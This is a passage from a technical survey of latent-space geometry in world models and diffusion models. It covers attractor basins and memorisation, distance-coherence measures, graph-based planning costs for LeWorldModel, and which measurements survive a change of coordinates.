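| Distance to neighbouring encodings | 42.6 | 32.4 | 89.4 | 68.6 |
| Reconstruction error | 49.5 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 23.6 |

The path score works well, but it still accepts 26% to 30% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The wide margins on scenes partly reflect weak baselines, some of which did worse than guessing. On textures, the best baseline was less than three points behind. The average includes the start of the path, so the result doesn't show whether unfamiliar images end in different basins or just start further away.

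### Basin width in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their networks are trained as denoisers, so the link between field and density is better supported for these models. Three papers from 2026 study basins around training examples, but they define the basins differently.

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained a model on 4,096 patterns of 36 black or white pixels, in which every group of three pixels had an even number of black ones. The researchers moved in small steps from each of 30 training patterns towards a neighbouring pattern, and tested how far they could go and still have a single application of the denoiser return the training pattern. This test doesn't show where repeated applications of the denoiser lead.

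After 14,000 training steps, the basins of training patterns and of neighbours that broke the rule were about equally wide. By 119,000 steps, the training patterns' basins had expanded into those of the rule-breaking neighbours. Neighbours that followed the rule but were not in the training set had basins as wide as those of the training patterns. By 492,000 steps, the training patterns' basins had also expanded into those of the rule-following neighbours, and the model had begun to reproduce its training data. The basins widened first because the model learned the rule and then because it memorised examples. Measuring only the training patterns could not have distinguished these two causes.

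In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) measured width differently, by finding how much noise they could add to an image before the model no longer recovered it and computing the volume of a ball with the corresponding radius. This volume is only a rough indicator, because the real basin may be far from round. In a model trained on 1,024 faces, the average volume grew for training images and shrank for held-out ones. They also measured how consistently the arrows around an image point inwards, which separated training from held-out images after 65,000 training steps. The first copies appeared among generated images only after 90,000 steps.

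They then added a little noise to generated images and removed it again, up to 500 times, which resembles repeated encoding and decoding. They counted an image as a copy if the closest training image was less than a third as far away as the second closest. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, the procedure raised the share of copies from 0.1% to over 30%.

However, many attractors were not copies of training images. In a model of small photographs with one noise setting, early in training, 50.9% of runs settled on images that matched no single training example, such as stripes or nearly uniform colours. This share fell to 16.0% and later to 0.98%. An attractor therefore has to be compared with the training data before it can count as evidence of memorisation.

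Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, define a basin more strictly. A state belongs to it only if the output will be a memorised image whatever disturbances are added during sampling, as long as each stays within a fixed size limit. If the limit is zero, the basin is the set of states that lead to a memorised image, and raising the limit can only shrink it. Basin sizes are therefore comparable only when the sampling procedure and the limit are the same.

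Testing all possible disturbances would take too long, so Jaziri and colleagues look in the Jacobian for a sign that a run has entered a basin. Around the point of entry, the map becomes far more sensitive to change in one direction than in the others, and then its sensitivity in the other directions catches up. Runs that don't end in a memorised image show a weaker version of the same pattern.

### What the round trip says about an agent

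In the two-room example, the round-trip attractor came from a flaw in the decoder. If the decoder pulled the dot towards the door instead, the attractor would move to the door, but the encoder, the transition model and the agent's plans would stay the same. The attractors are therefore evidence about the encoder, the decoder and their training data, not about what the agent predicts or does.

This matters in practice because some encoders have no decoder of their own. The appendix of *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* pairs two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with decoders that other researchers had trained for them. Over 300 rounds, the latent steps shortened until about round 150, then levelled off. The paper suggests that the states had reached an attracting region rather than a point, or that the contraction had become very weak. Using a different decoder with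 the same encoder could change either result.

For an agent like PlaNet, whose encoder and decoder train together on its own experience, the attractors might still reveal stored images from a few episodes or help detect observations unlike anything the agent has seen. Showing that the agent's predictions are wrong would require testing the transition model.

Predictive maps can memorise too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames from the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and the last frame into the first. When they applied the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, it reproduced the whole sequence as a limit cycle. A transition model trained on very few episodes might similarly memorise them, and its rollouts would then drift towards the recorded sequences. Testing the round-trip map could fail to reveal this, because that map doesn't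 include the transition model.

Diffusion models are a partial exception because some agents use them to generate actions or plans. These agents run the denoising map whenever they make a decision, so a basin around a training example could lead them to repeat a recorded action sequence in the wrong situation. The basin measurements above come from images and binary patterns, so this risk would have to be measured in the agents' policies.

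## Distance-based coherence

The two-room planner picks the plan whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal. This works only if states that are closer to the goal in latent space are also closer to it in the rooms. Distance-based coherence is the degree to which this condition holds. Measuring it requires only a set of encoded states and something to compare their distances with, not a map that moves the states.

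### Five measures

In the table, zᵢ is the encoding of the environment state xᵢ, and d is a distance in the environment. The last column gives the score to expect from random latent states with many coordinates.

| Measure | Definition | Reference | Score for random latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Spearman correlation between ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ and d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over many pairs | distance in the environment | 0 |
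| Triple ordering | share of cases with d(xᵢ, g) < d(xⱼ, g) in which zᵢ is also closer than zⱼ to the encoded goal | order of distances to a goal g | 50% |
| Neighbour agreement | average share of a state's k nearest latent neighbours that have the same label as the state | labels, such as the room | Σp², where p is the frequency of each label |
| Temporal correlation | Spearman correlation between ‖zₜ − zₛ‖ and the time between t and s | elapsed time | 0 |
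| Tortuosity | Σ‖zₗ₊₁ − zₗ‖ / ‖z_L − z₁‖ over a path of L states | a straight line | about L − 1 |

The Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank and correlates the ranks. For m pairs without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 if both sets of distances have the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. All five scores also depend on the latent coordinates, because stretching one coordinate changes which states are close.

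The score for random states matters most for neighbour agreement. If 90% of the states have one label and 10% have another, randomly chosen neighbours agree 82% of the time.

The distance correlation depends on which environment distance we choose. Two points on opposite sides of the wall in the two-room environment can be a few pixels apart in a straight line, but far apart for a dot that has to use the door. Path length takes the door into account. Another option is commute time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one state to another and back. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) builds on the fact that there is a latent space in which squared distances are proportional to commute times. In a corridor, commute time and path length put states in the same order. In two rooms, a random walk takes a long time to find the door, so commute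 time separates the rooms more strongly than path length does.

The choice of pairs matters too, because a single correlation over all pairs can hide differences between near and distant ones. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) compares embeddings learned for different time horizons in a maze. With a horizon of 1, the correlation was 0.95 for pairs at most eight steps apart and −0.01 for more distant pairs. With a horizon of 256, it was 0.58 for the near pairs and 0.97 for the distant ones.

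### Why order matters more than exact distances

Latent distances often can't match path lengths exactly. Suppose four places, numbered in order, form a ring, and each step leads to a neighbouring place. Places 1 and 3 are two steps apart, whether the agent goes through 2 or through 4. If every latent distance equals the number of steps, places 2 and 4 must both lie halfway between 1 and 3, which puts them at the same point. But 2 and 4 are also two steps apart, so they can't share a point.

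In *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026) prove that exact agreement forces every shortest rollout to be a straight line in latent space. They argue that a planner needs only the weaker condition that moving forward along a shortest rollout never makes its end appear farther away. Putting the four places at the corners of a square satisfies this condition. On the way from place 1 to place 3, for example, the distance to the goal falls from 1.41 to 1 and then to 0.

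A planner also compares states that don't lie on the same shortest path, and triple ordering includes those comparisons. Tortuosity instead measures how far a path is from straight, and it can be high even when the distances are perfectly ordered. For example, in the latent space based on commute time, squared distances add up along a corridor, so a corridor of ten equal steps has a tortuosity of √10, or about 3.2.

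### Temporal coherence and smooth inputs

Temporal correlation is convenient because it requires only the order of the states. But a high score is weak evidence that the latent space reflects the environment. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and back at constant speed. An encoder that outputs the agent's exact position scores only 0.37, because the start and end of the walk have the same encoding but are far apart in time. If the corridor gets steadily darker throughout the walk, an encoder that outputs only the brightness scores 1.

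Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, give a formula that helps explain this. If the latent coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, the average squared distance between states h steps apart is

2n(1 − ρₕ)

where n is the number of coordinates and ρₕ is the average correlation between a coordinate's value and its value h steps later. Distances therefore grow with elapsed time whenever the coordinates change slowly. Since consecutive images are usually similar, many untrained encoders would produce this pattern too. The formula also limits how far temporal coherence can reach. If ρₕ = 0.9ʰ, the average squared distance reaches 65% of its maximum after 10 steps and 99.5% after 50, so it can barely distinguish a gap of 50 steps from a gap of 100.

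Han, You and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics*, trained a network on brain recordings from some animals and tested it on others. One score, local linearity, was the share of variance within a short stretch of the latent path that a single direction explains. On zebrafish recordings, the network scored 0.911 and principal component analysis scored 0.887. Principal component analysis does not model dynamics, so most of this smoothness probably comes from the recordings. The gap was larger for mouse recordings, at 0.896 and 0.699 in one of the two datasets. But the network's input is an overlapping window of activity around each moment, which would make its output smoother.

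Han and colleagues also measured the time between each state and its nearest latent neighbour, as a fraction of the recording's length. Two random moments in a recording are, on average, a third of its length apart. On the zebrafish data, the trained network scored 0.145, while two of the comparison methods scored 0.328 and 0.332, about what random neighbours would give.

*Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes a control that shuffles the time order within each trajectory without changing the latent states. If a score falls after shuffling, it depends on the order of events. But smooth inputs would produce the same fall, so when measuring temporal coherence, it is more informative to also compute the score for the raw observations and an untrained encoder.

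### Explorers and exploiters in a maze

An agent's experience can also affect the geometry it learns. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated tree-shaped maze with 127 nodes. The agent starts each run at the root and can go left, right or back. One dead end contains a reward. The agent's model predicts a 16-dimensional latent state from a recurrent state, the current node and the intended action. It then uses the latent state and the updated recurrent state to predict the next node and the chance of a reward.

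An exploring agent favours actions whose outcomes it expects to be most informative. At each exploring step, it switches with probability p to heading for the reward, using what it has learned about the reward's location. After reaching the reward, it explores again. Agents with p = 0 only explore, and agents with a high p mostly exploit what they have learned. All agents had the same network, training loss and maze.

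Shilova and colleagues computed three geometry measures. The first and third use segments in which the agent moves only away from the root or only toward it.

- **Depth alignment** is |Spearman(PC₁(z), depth)|, where PC₁(z) is the position of each latent state in the segment along the segment's first principal component. A high value means that the latent states follow the order of maze depth.
- **Direction agreement** is the share of a state's k nearest latent neighbours that belong to a move in the same direction, inward or outward.
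- **Tortuosity** is the path length of the segment divided by its end-to-end distance, as in the table.

The paper plots the latent states with UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two or three, but computes the measures in the original 16 dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together and can distort longer distances, which could skew measures computed from the plot. Across 30 training runs per setting, the explorers did better on average on all three measures, with higher depth alignment, higher direction agreement and lower tortuosity. The paper shows the averages for both groups only in a plot, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

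Because only p differed, the difference in behaviour must have caused the difference in scores, but the scores may overstate the difference in geometry. Depth alignment averages 0.67 for three states in random order, but below 0.4 for six, the number of moves from the root to a dead end. Short segments also tend to have low tortuosity. If explorers turn back more often, their segments are shorter, and both scores would improve without any change in what the model has learned. Running the same recorded paths through all the models would rule this out.

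Direction agreement is also limited because a network can separate the two directions without learning anything about the maze, since the intended action is an input to the latent state and "back" always means inward. That input can't fully explain why explorers separated the directions better, because all the agents received the same kind of input.

The agents with the best geometry were not the best at finding the reward. Pure explorers predicted the maze accurately but didn't seek out the reward. The agents that reached it fastest had a p of about 0.025 to 0.05. Very reward-driven agents were slower because they relied on incomplete maps.

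For each of several real mice, Shilova and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model on the mouse's recorded paths through a maze with the same structure. Models trained on mice that visited the maze more evenly scored better on all three measures. The researchers describe this as an association because nobody controlled how the mice behaved. They did not record the animals' brain activity.

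### Straight-line and manifold distance

A latent space can contain every position in an environment and still have misleading straight-line distances. Suppose an encoder places a corridor along a 300-degree arc of a circle with radius 1. A point at an angle of θ radians from the start is 2 sin(θ/2) away in a straight line and θ away along the arc.

| Place in the corridor | Straight-line distance from the start | Distance along the arc |
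|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (150°) | 1.93 | 2.62 |
| Far end (300°) | 1.00 | 5.24 |

The far end is twice as far away as the midpoint, but in a straight line it appears about half as far. The distance along the arc is the manifold distance, the length of the shortest path that stays where the encoded data lie. A manifold is a space, such as a curve or a sheet, that looks flat at a small enough scale and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The manifold distance is proportional to the distance in the corridor because the encoder stretches the corridor evenly.

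When an agent walks from the far end of the corridor to a goal at the start, its straight-line distance to the goal rises from 1.00 to 2.00 and then falls. The distance doesn't drop below 1.00 until the agent has covered 80% of the corridor. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead would therefore stay at the far end. The distance correlation measured from the start is 1 over the nearest 60% of the corridor but only 0.49 over the whole corridor.

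### Cost basins in the two-room environment

In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in LeWorldModel (LeWM). They trained the model with its published recipe and tested the usual planner, which minimizes the squared straight-line distance to the encoded goal. In the two-room environment, with each start and goal in different rooms, the agent reached 91% of goals that were 25 steps away in the recorded data, but only 27% of goals 75 steps away.

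To see why, they placed the dot at 1,882 positions, encoded the image for each one and mapped the cost for a given goal. The cost was low around the goal, but also in some regions far from it, and in every failed episode the agent got stuck far from the goal. In three failures they describe in detail, the agent stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal, measured along the shortest path, at positions whose costs were among the lowest 3%, 5% and 30% on the map.

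The paper's "basins" are cost basins, regions around local minima of the planner's cost. The transition model doesn't pull latent states into them. If we treat the planner as a policy, the resulting policy map may well have an attractor there, since the agent stays. But a different cost could remove that attractor without changing the encoder or the transition model.

For one goal, the team compared the cost with the length of the shortest path. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over all positions. The agent counts as successful within 16 pixels, so for this goal, the area where they found a reliable order was smaller than the area where the agent had already succeeded.

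The latent coordinates still encoded the dot's position, however. You et al. used five methods to reduce the 192 coordinates to two, then measured the rank correlation between distances in each two-dimensional result and straight-line distances in the rooms.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | close neighbours | 0.92 |
| t-SNE | close neighbours | 0.83 |
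| Isomap | path lengths through close neighbours | 0.81 |
| Principal component analysis | the two directions with the most variance | 0.52 |
| Metric multidimensional scaling | all straight-line distances | 0.32 |

The three methods based on neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, while the other two folded it onto itself. A linear projection can still preserve the layout, since the linear read-out of Maes and colleagues recovered the dot's position almost perfectly. Principal component analysis probably misses the layout for the same reason as in the corridor with changing wallpaper. Straight-line distance has a similar weakness, because it adds up the differences in all directions, whether or not they encode position.

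### Measuring distance through a graph

You and colleagues concluded that the latent states lie near a curved manifold and that the planner should measure distance along it. Since there is no formula for this manifold, they estimated the distance with a graph:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different episode. These are the nodes.
2. Connect two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest nodes. The length of the connection is the straight-line distance between them.
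3. If the graph is in several pieces, add the shortest possible connection between two of them, and repeat until everything is connected.
4. Compute the shortest path length Dᵢⱼ between every pair of nodes vᵢ and vⱼ.
5. During planning, find the four nodes nearest to the predicted state q and the four nearest to the encoded goal g.
6. Take the smallest value of ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖ over the 16 combinations. If q and g are each at least as close to the other as to their own 15th-nearest node, use ‖q − g‖ instead.

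If we place nodes every 10 degrees along the corridor's arc and connect only adjacent ones, the graph distance between the ends is 5.23, close to the true distance of 5.24.

The encoder and the transition model stay the same, and the graph needs neither actions nor the order of the images. The graph made a single planning computation at most 7% slower. In the two-room environment, the new cost formed one clean basin around the goal. The rank correlation between this cost and path length was 0.94 across many pairs of positions.

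The table gives the success rates for the farthest goals, which are 75 steps away in the two rooms and 100 in the other tasks. Each rate covers 300 pairs of starts and goals, with three planning runs per pair. The middle column is a control that keeps the same nodes but replaces the path length between them with the straight-line distance.

| Task | Straight-line cost | Straight lines between nodes | Graph cost |
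|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher (moving a two-link arm) | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a gripper) | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

The control is important because the graph cost also penalises predicted states far from any encoded training image. This penalty alone could have improved planning, since a planner can exploit errors in the transition model by finding such states. The penalty accounts for some of the improvement in the two rooms, but the path lengths account for most of it there and nearly all of it elsewhere. Searching four times as many candidate plans also helped little, improving planning with the straight-line cost by at most 3.2 percentage points at the farthest goals.

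For goals 25 steps away, the two cost functions performed about equally well on Reacher and PushT. This fits the explanation, since straight-line distance is reliable at short range.

### Planning with exact predictions

The graph cost might still have helped only because it compensated for bad predictions. To test this, You and colleagues replaced the transition model with an oracle predictor, which runs each candidate plan in the simulator and encodes the true final image. They used 100 pairs per task and distance, with one planning run each, and left out Reacher.

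With exact predictions, the graph cost beat the straight-line cost by 16 to 81 points in eight of nine settings. At the farthest goals in the two rooms, the graph cost reached 100%, compared with 19% for the straight-line cost, so the problem there lies mainly in the cost rather than the predictions.

In the two rooms, the straight-line cost did 5 to 8 points worse with exact predictions from an oracle than with the learned transition model. At the nearest goals, it failed on 16 pairs with the oracle but succeeded on 11 of them with the learned model. In those 11, the oracle-guided agent stopped beside the doorway, where a direct move towards the goal would first raise the cost. You et al. suggest that an error in the learned model can lower the predicted cost of such a move and so free the agent by accident. If so, better predictions can reduce success when the distance is misleading.

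On Cube and PushT, the oracle raised the graph cost's success rate by 7 to 24 points, but at the farthest goals the rate was still only 74% on Cube and 36% on PushT. Contact between objects may be one reason. A gripper holding a cube looks almost the same as one a few millimetres away from it, but only the first can lift the cube. If their latent states are neighbours, a graph built from neighbours treats them as nearly equivalent. The graph's connections also work in both directions, whereas some moves are hard to reverse.

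### Shortcuts and coverage

A neighbour graph follows the manifold only if no connections cross the gaps. On the arc, if nodes lie every 10 degrees and each is connected to its seven nearest nodes, the two ends become neighbours and the distance between them falls from about 5.2 to 1.00. If nodes lie every 30 degrees, three neighbours are enough to cause the same shortcut. The right number of neighbours therefore depends on how densely the nodes cover the space.

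In the two-room experiments, the success rate depended on the number of neighbours and nodes in the graph. On one set of 100 pairs at the farthest distance, it was 96% to 98% with 5, 10 or 15 neighbours, but 69% with 30 and 45% with 60. With 15 neighbours, it fell to 73% when the graph had 2,500 nodes and 57% when it had 625. The five graphs that did worse were also the only five with connections through the wall between the rooms. All five still did better than the straight-line cost, which had a 24% success rate on these pairs. Neither setting had much effect on the results for Reacher.

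Changing the number of nodes or neighbours affects more than the shortcuts. A repetition with a newly trained model gives more direct evidence of the shortcuts' effect. One graph happened to have two connections through the wall, and the agent solved 16% of the 33 pairs whose shortest graph path used them, compared with 96% of the other 67.

The team could identify these connections because they knew where the dot was in each image. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody could check the graph against a floor plan. Building the graph from recorded transitions, as older planning methods do, would avoid connections through a wall but would require the order of the observations. All the tests of the graph cost used starts and goals from the world model's training episodes, so its performance on goals outside the training data is unknown.

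### A latent space that may not be a manifold

The graph's success supports the idea of a curved manifold, but other agents' latent spaces may be structured differently. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. They recorded about 4,500 images from 250 games and examined how an early layer of the agent's network represented them.

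The method is to count how many other states lie within a distance r of each state. If the states are spread evenly over an n-dimensional manifold, the count is roughly proportional to rⁿ for small r. Doubling the radius gives about four times as many states on a sheet and eight times as many in a three-dimensional region. The slope of log(count) against log(r) estimates the local dimension n.

The estimates of local dimension ranged from 6 to 21 and fell into four clusters, whereas on a manifold they should be about the same everywhere. Curry and colleagues conclude that the latent space is better described as a stratified space, which joins pieces of different dimension, like a sheet with a thread attached. The dimension tended to be higher in states with more spotlights, which makes sense because the agent has to keep track of more positions.

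However, small errors can change these dimension estimates a lot, because they depend on how quickly the radius grows between roughly the 50th and the 90th neighbour. This growth is only about 10% in six dimensions and 3% in 21. When the paper fixed the radius instead, the estimates went up to 45. The agent also visits some situations more often than others, and this uneven sampling can change the slope even on a true manifold.

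For some states, the slope flattened and then steepened again. The paper treats this as further evidence against a manifold, but a folded manifold can produce the same pattern. On the arc, a growing circle around one end reaches the other end at a radius of 1.00, and the slope doubles at that point. You et al. found this kind of folding in LeWM.

The study is therefore a good reason not to assume a manifold, but it doesn't settle the question even for this agent. It also has limited relevance to the graph cost, because shortest paths through neighbours don't require the same dimension everywhere. The method could therefore work on a stratified space too, although differences in dimension would make it harder to choose one number of neighbours for the whole space.

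### Training a separate space for distance

Zhao and colleagues trained a new latent space instead of changing how the planner measures distance. They point out that LeWM's training pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Two 192-dimensional states drawn independently from such a distribution lie about 19.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Unrelated states would therefore all appear about equally far apart. This is compatible with a curved manifold, since a sheet that winds through many dimensions can produce the same effect.

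The model has two latent spaces. In the first, it predicts the results of individual actions. The second encodes short sequences of states from the first, and the model uses it to predict the results of longer action sequences. The planner chooses intermediate goals in the second space and uses the first to reach them. Near the final goal, it measures distance in the first space again, because the second may not capture small differences that matter there.

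The second space ordered distant states better. On Reacher, the rank correlation between latent distance and joint-angle distance was 0.562 in the second space, 0.318 in the first and 0.190 in LeWM. In the two rooms, the second space ordered 84.9% of triples correctly for the most distant states. When Zhao and colleagues simply joined the same sequence of states into one long vector, the figure was 51.0%, close to chance, so the gain came from training, not from the longer input.

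With goals 100 steps away in the two rooms, the full model succeeded in 92.5% of attempts and LeWM in 27%. The first space alone, with the same training, reached about 69%. Zhao and colleagues had trained it to predict several steps ahead instead of one, so much of the gain over LeWM came from changes to the first space. The second space and its planner added about 24 points.

The two studies tested different starts and goals, so their success rates are not directly comparable. LeWM alone reached 54% on Cube at 100 steps in one study and 35% in the other. Applying the graph cost to Zhao and colleagues' first space would show how much of the 24-point gain a better distance could provide without a new space.

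## Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Zhao and colleagues improved the ordering of distances by training a second latent space. The environment stayed the same, so the distances must depend partly on the coordinates that training happens to produce. This leads to a general objection to measurements of latent geometry:

1. Training determines a network's latent coordinates only up to changes that the rest of the network can undo.
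2. Two networks that differ only by such a change behave identically.
3. A measurement that differs between them therefore doesn't describe what they have learned in common.

Given an agent with encoder E, transition model F and policy π, we can use any invertible function h to build a second agent that takes the same action for every image. The second agent's encoder outputs w = h(E(o)), its transition model computes h(F(h⁻¹(w), a)), and its policy picks π(h⁻¹(w)). If h is linear, the next layer can undo it exactly with different weights. Undoing a nonlinear h may take extra layers, so the architecture limits which choices of h are possible.

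If h is the change of coordinates, f the original policy map and g the recoded one, then h(f(z)) = g(h(z)) for every state z. When h and its inverse are both continuous, h is a conjugacy. Unlike a semiconjugacy, it can't merge two states into one. In continuous time, *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes conjugacy from topological equivalence, a looser relation that lets matching paths run at different speeds. Conjugacy is more useful for an agent that plans five steps ahead, because the number of steps matters.

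### One map in two coordinate systems

Take f(z) = 1.25z − 0.25z³ on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, and recode each state as w = exp(z). The recoded map is

g(w) = exp(1.25 ln w − 0.25(ln w)³)

| Measurement | In z | In w |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | −1 and 1 | 0.37 and 2.72 |
| Border between the basins | 0 | 1 |
| Slope at each attractor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right-hand basin's share of an evenly spread sample | 50% | 82% |
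| Distance from the border to the state z = 1 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Distance from the border to the state z = −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.70 |

The attractors and the border are the same states as before, written in new coordinates. Applying g repeatedly to h(z) gives the same result as applying f to z the same number of times and then recoding with h, so if z converges to an attractor, h(z) converges to the recoded attractor. *Transfinite Topological Dynamics* (2025) proves a corresponding result about attractors and basins for a more general kind of system.

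Changing coordinates with h leaves the slope at an attractor the same. By the chain rule, the recoded slope is the original slope times h′(f(z)) and divided by h′(z). At a fixed point, f(z) = z, so the two factors cancel, but at other points they generally don't.

The basin share changes because the interval now runs from 0.22 to 4.48, and most of its length is to the right of the border at 1. If researchers recorded 1,000 states from an agent and used the same states in both coordinate systems, the share would not change.

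The recoding also changes which of two states is closer to the border. The state at z = −1.2 is farther from the border than the state at z = 1 before the recoding, but nearer after it.

### Sorting the measurements

The table sorts the measurements from earlier sections by the widest class of recodings that leaves them unchanged. Each of the first four classes contains the ones below it, so a measurement that is unchanged by every conjugacy is also unchanged by every rotation.

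| Recodings | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| All conjugacies | number of fixed points, cycles and attractors; which states share a basin; which recurrent regions lead to which; steps taken between matching regions; basin shares and transition matrices, if both use the same states and matching clusters |
| Smooth conjugacies with a smooth inverse | eigenvalues at fixed points, and therefore time constants; pullback distances, explained below |
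| Linear recodings | accuracy of a linear read-out; divergence; basin share of a sample spread evenly over matching regions |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scalings | order of distances, and so distance correlation, triple ordering and nearest neighbours; tortuosity; share of variance in each principal component; whether a field has a potential |
| Not even all of these | values of single coordinates; speed compared with a fixed tolerance; a Morse graph computed on a fixed coarse grid |

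The slope at an attractor can change if the recoding isn't smooth in both directions. For example, the map z → z/2 has slope 0.5 at its attractor, 0. The recoding w = z³ is continuous in both directions, but its inverse has an infinite slope at 0. In the new coordinate, the map becomes w → w/8, with slope 0.125. The attractor is still there, but states appear to approach it faster.

The speed and direction of a transition field are especially easy to change. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) states a theorem for smooth fields in continuous time, according to which a smooth recoding can turn the field around any point that isn't a fixed point into parallel arrows of equal length. A ghost, which has no fixed point, is a good example. If we recode the position κ in the ghost equation dκ/dt = r + κ² as

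y = arctan(κ/√r)/√r

then dy/dt = 1, and the slow region has disappeared. But the range of y is π/√r long, so the state still needs a time of π/√r to get through. The recoding replaces slow movement with a longer distance. A paper that reports a slow region can therefore make its claim independent of the coordinates by reporting how many steps the state takes to leave a specified set of states.

### When the coordinates affect behaviour

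The objection's second premise fails for an agent that uses its coordinates directly, as the two-room planner does when it compares distances to the goal. Suppose the goal is z = 0 and two plans end at z = 1 and z = −1.2. A planner that measures distance in z chooses the plan that ends at z = 1, but one that measures distance in w chooses the plan that ends at z = −1.2. The recoded agent would behave identically only if its planner measured distance in ln w.

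LeWorldModel's planner makes no such correction. The cost basins that You and colleagues found therefore give some information about how the agent behaves, even though another encoder could contain the same information without them. The fourth row of the table applies to this agent. Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scalings never change which of two plans ends closer to the goal.

Noise can make coordinates matter too. In z, both attractors are 1 away from the border. In w, the left one is 0.63 away and the right one 1.72. A disturbance of size 0.8 can therefore push a state from the left attractor into the other basin in w, but it can't do this from either attractor in z. The two agents then behave differently unless the recoding also applies to the noise.

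Training doesn't pick coordinates at random, and the first premise is too strong if it suggests otherwise. Ivashkov and colleagues' model, for example, learned near-uniform translations that its loss didn't require. LeWorldModel's loss favours a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. The only linear recodings that preserve such a distribution are rotations and reflections, along with shifts if the mean is free.

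However, this distribution doesn't determine the distances. Rotating each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius leaves a two-dimensional normal distribution unchanged, but it can change the distance between two states. Two states on the same ray, at distances 1 and 2 from the origin, start 1 apart. If the outer circle turns by 180 degrees and the inner one stays fixed, they end up 3 apart. The regularisation narrows down the possible coordinates, but experiments are needed to show whether repeated training gives similar distances.

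### Distances measured through the outputs

One way to avoid the problem is to measure a latent step by how much it changes the network's output. Let D be a decoder and J(z) its Jacobian. The pullback metric is the matrix

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

and the length of a small step δ is √(δᵀG(z)δ), which is approximately ‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖. To measure a path, we add up the lengths of its small steps. The pullback distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, or more exactly the greatest lower bound on the lengths of such paths.

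In the one-number example, suppose the decoder outputs z. After the recoding it must output ln w, whose slope is 1/w, so G(w) = 1/w². The distance from w = 1 to w = 2.72 is the integral of 1/w between them, which is 1, and the distance from w = 1 to the state that was originally at z = −1.2 is still 1.2. These match the original distances because the change in the decoder cancels the change in the coordinates.

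Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg's *Latent Space Oddity* (2018) is an early study of this kind of latent geometry. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove when the resulting distances are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them and retraining can't change them. They assume that:

- the latent space is compact;
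- the decoder is smooth, and no two latent states give the same output;
- the decoder's Jacobian has full column rank, so to first order every small latent step changes the output;
- all decoders under consideration cover the same set of outputs;
- the two trained models give exactly the same distribution of data, and their noise doesn't hide differences between decoder outputs.

Under these conditions, we can decode a state with one model and find the state in the other model that gives the same output. This correspondence preserves pullback distances, angles and volumes. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the decoded outputs form a manifold with zero curvature. Similarly, no flat map of the globe can preserve all distances on its surface.

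Experiments tested the theory by comparing distances between the same 100 pairs of test images across 30 models trained from different random starts. One set of models learned three kinds of handwritten digit and met the assumptions about the decoder. The other set learned faces with an ordinary decoder that might give the same output for different states. In both cases, pullback distances varied less between models, relative to their average size, than straight-line distances did.

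The reported p-values of 1.00 are not strong evidence that pullback distances vary less, because that was the null hypothesis. But the t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces, would be strong evidence for it in a test with the opposite null hypothesis. These statistics probably understate the uncertainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models. Syrota and colleagues also cite earlier work that found straight-line distances stable enough for practical use.

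### Which output to use

A world model like LeWorldModel doesn't meet these conditions throughout its latent space. If a decoder produced only two-room images, its output wouldn't change along 190 of the 192 latent directions at each point, so its Jacobian couldn't have full column rank. The theorem could still apply to the two-dimensional sheet of encoded images if researchers first found coordinates for the sheet.

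The result also depends on how we compare outputs. In the two rooms, the direct pixel difference between two images stops growing once the dots no longer overlap. The pullback distance adds up small changes along the whole path, so it keeps growing as the dot moves. It also includes the detour through the door if the latent region contains only permitted positions. But measuring change in pixels can give too much weight to irrelevant changes. A large cloud drifting across the view could count for more than a small key that the agent needs.

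We can also use the agent's action probabilities or predicted rewards as the output. Two latent states that represent different places may then have distance zero, if every state on a path between them leads to the same action probabilities. This distance is reasonable for claims about the current policy, but not about everything the agent represents.

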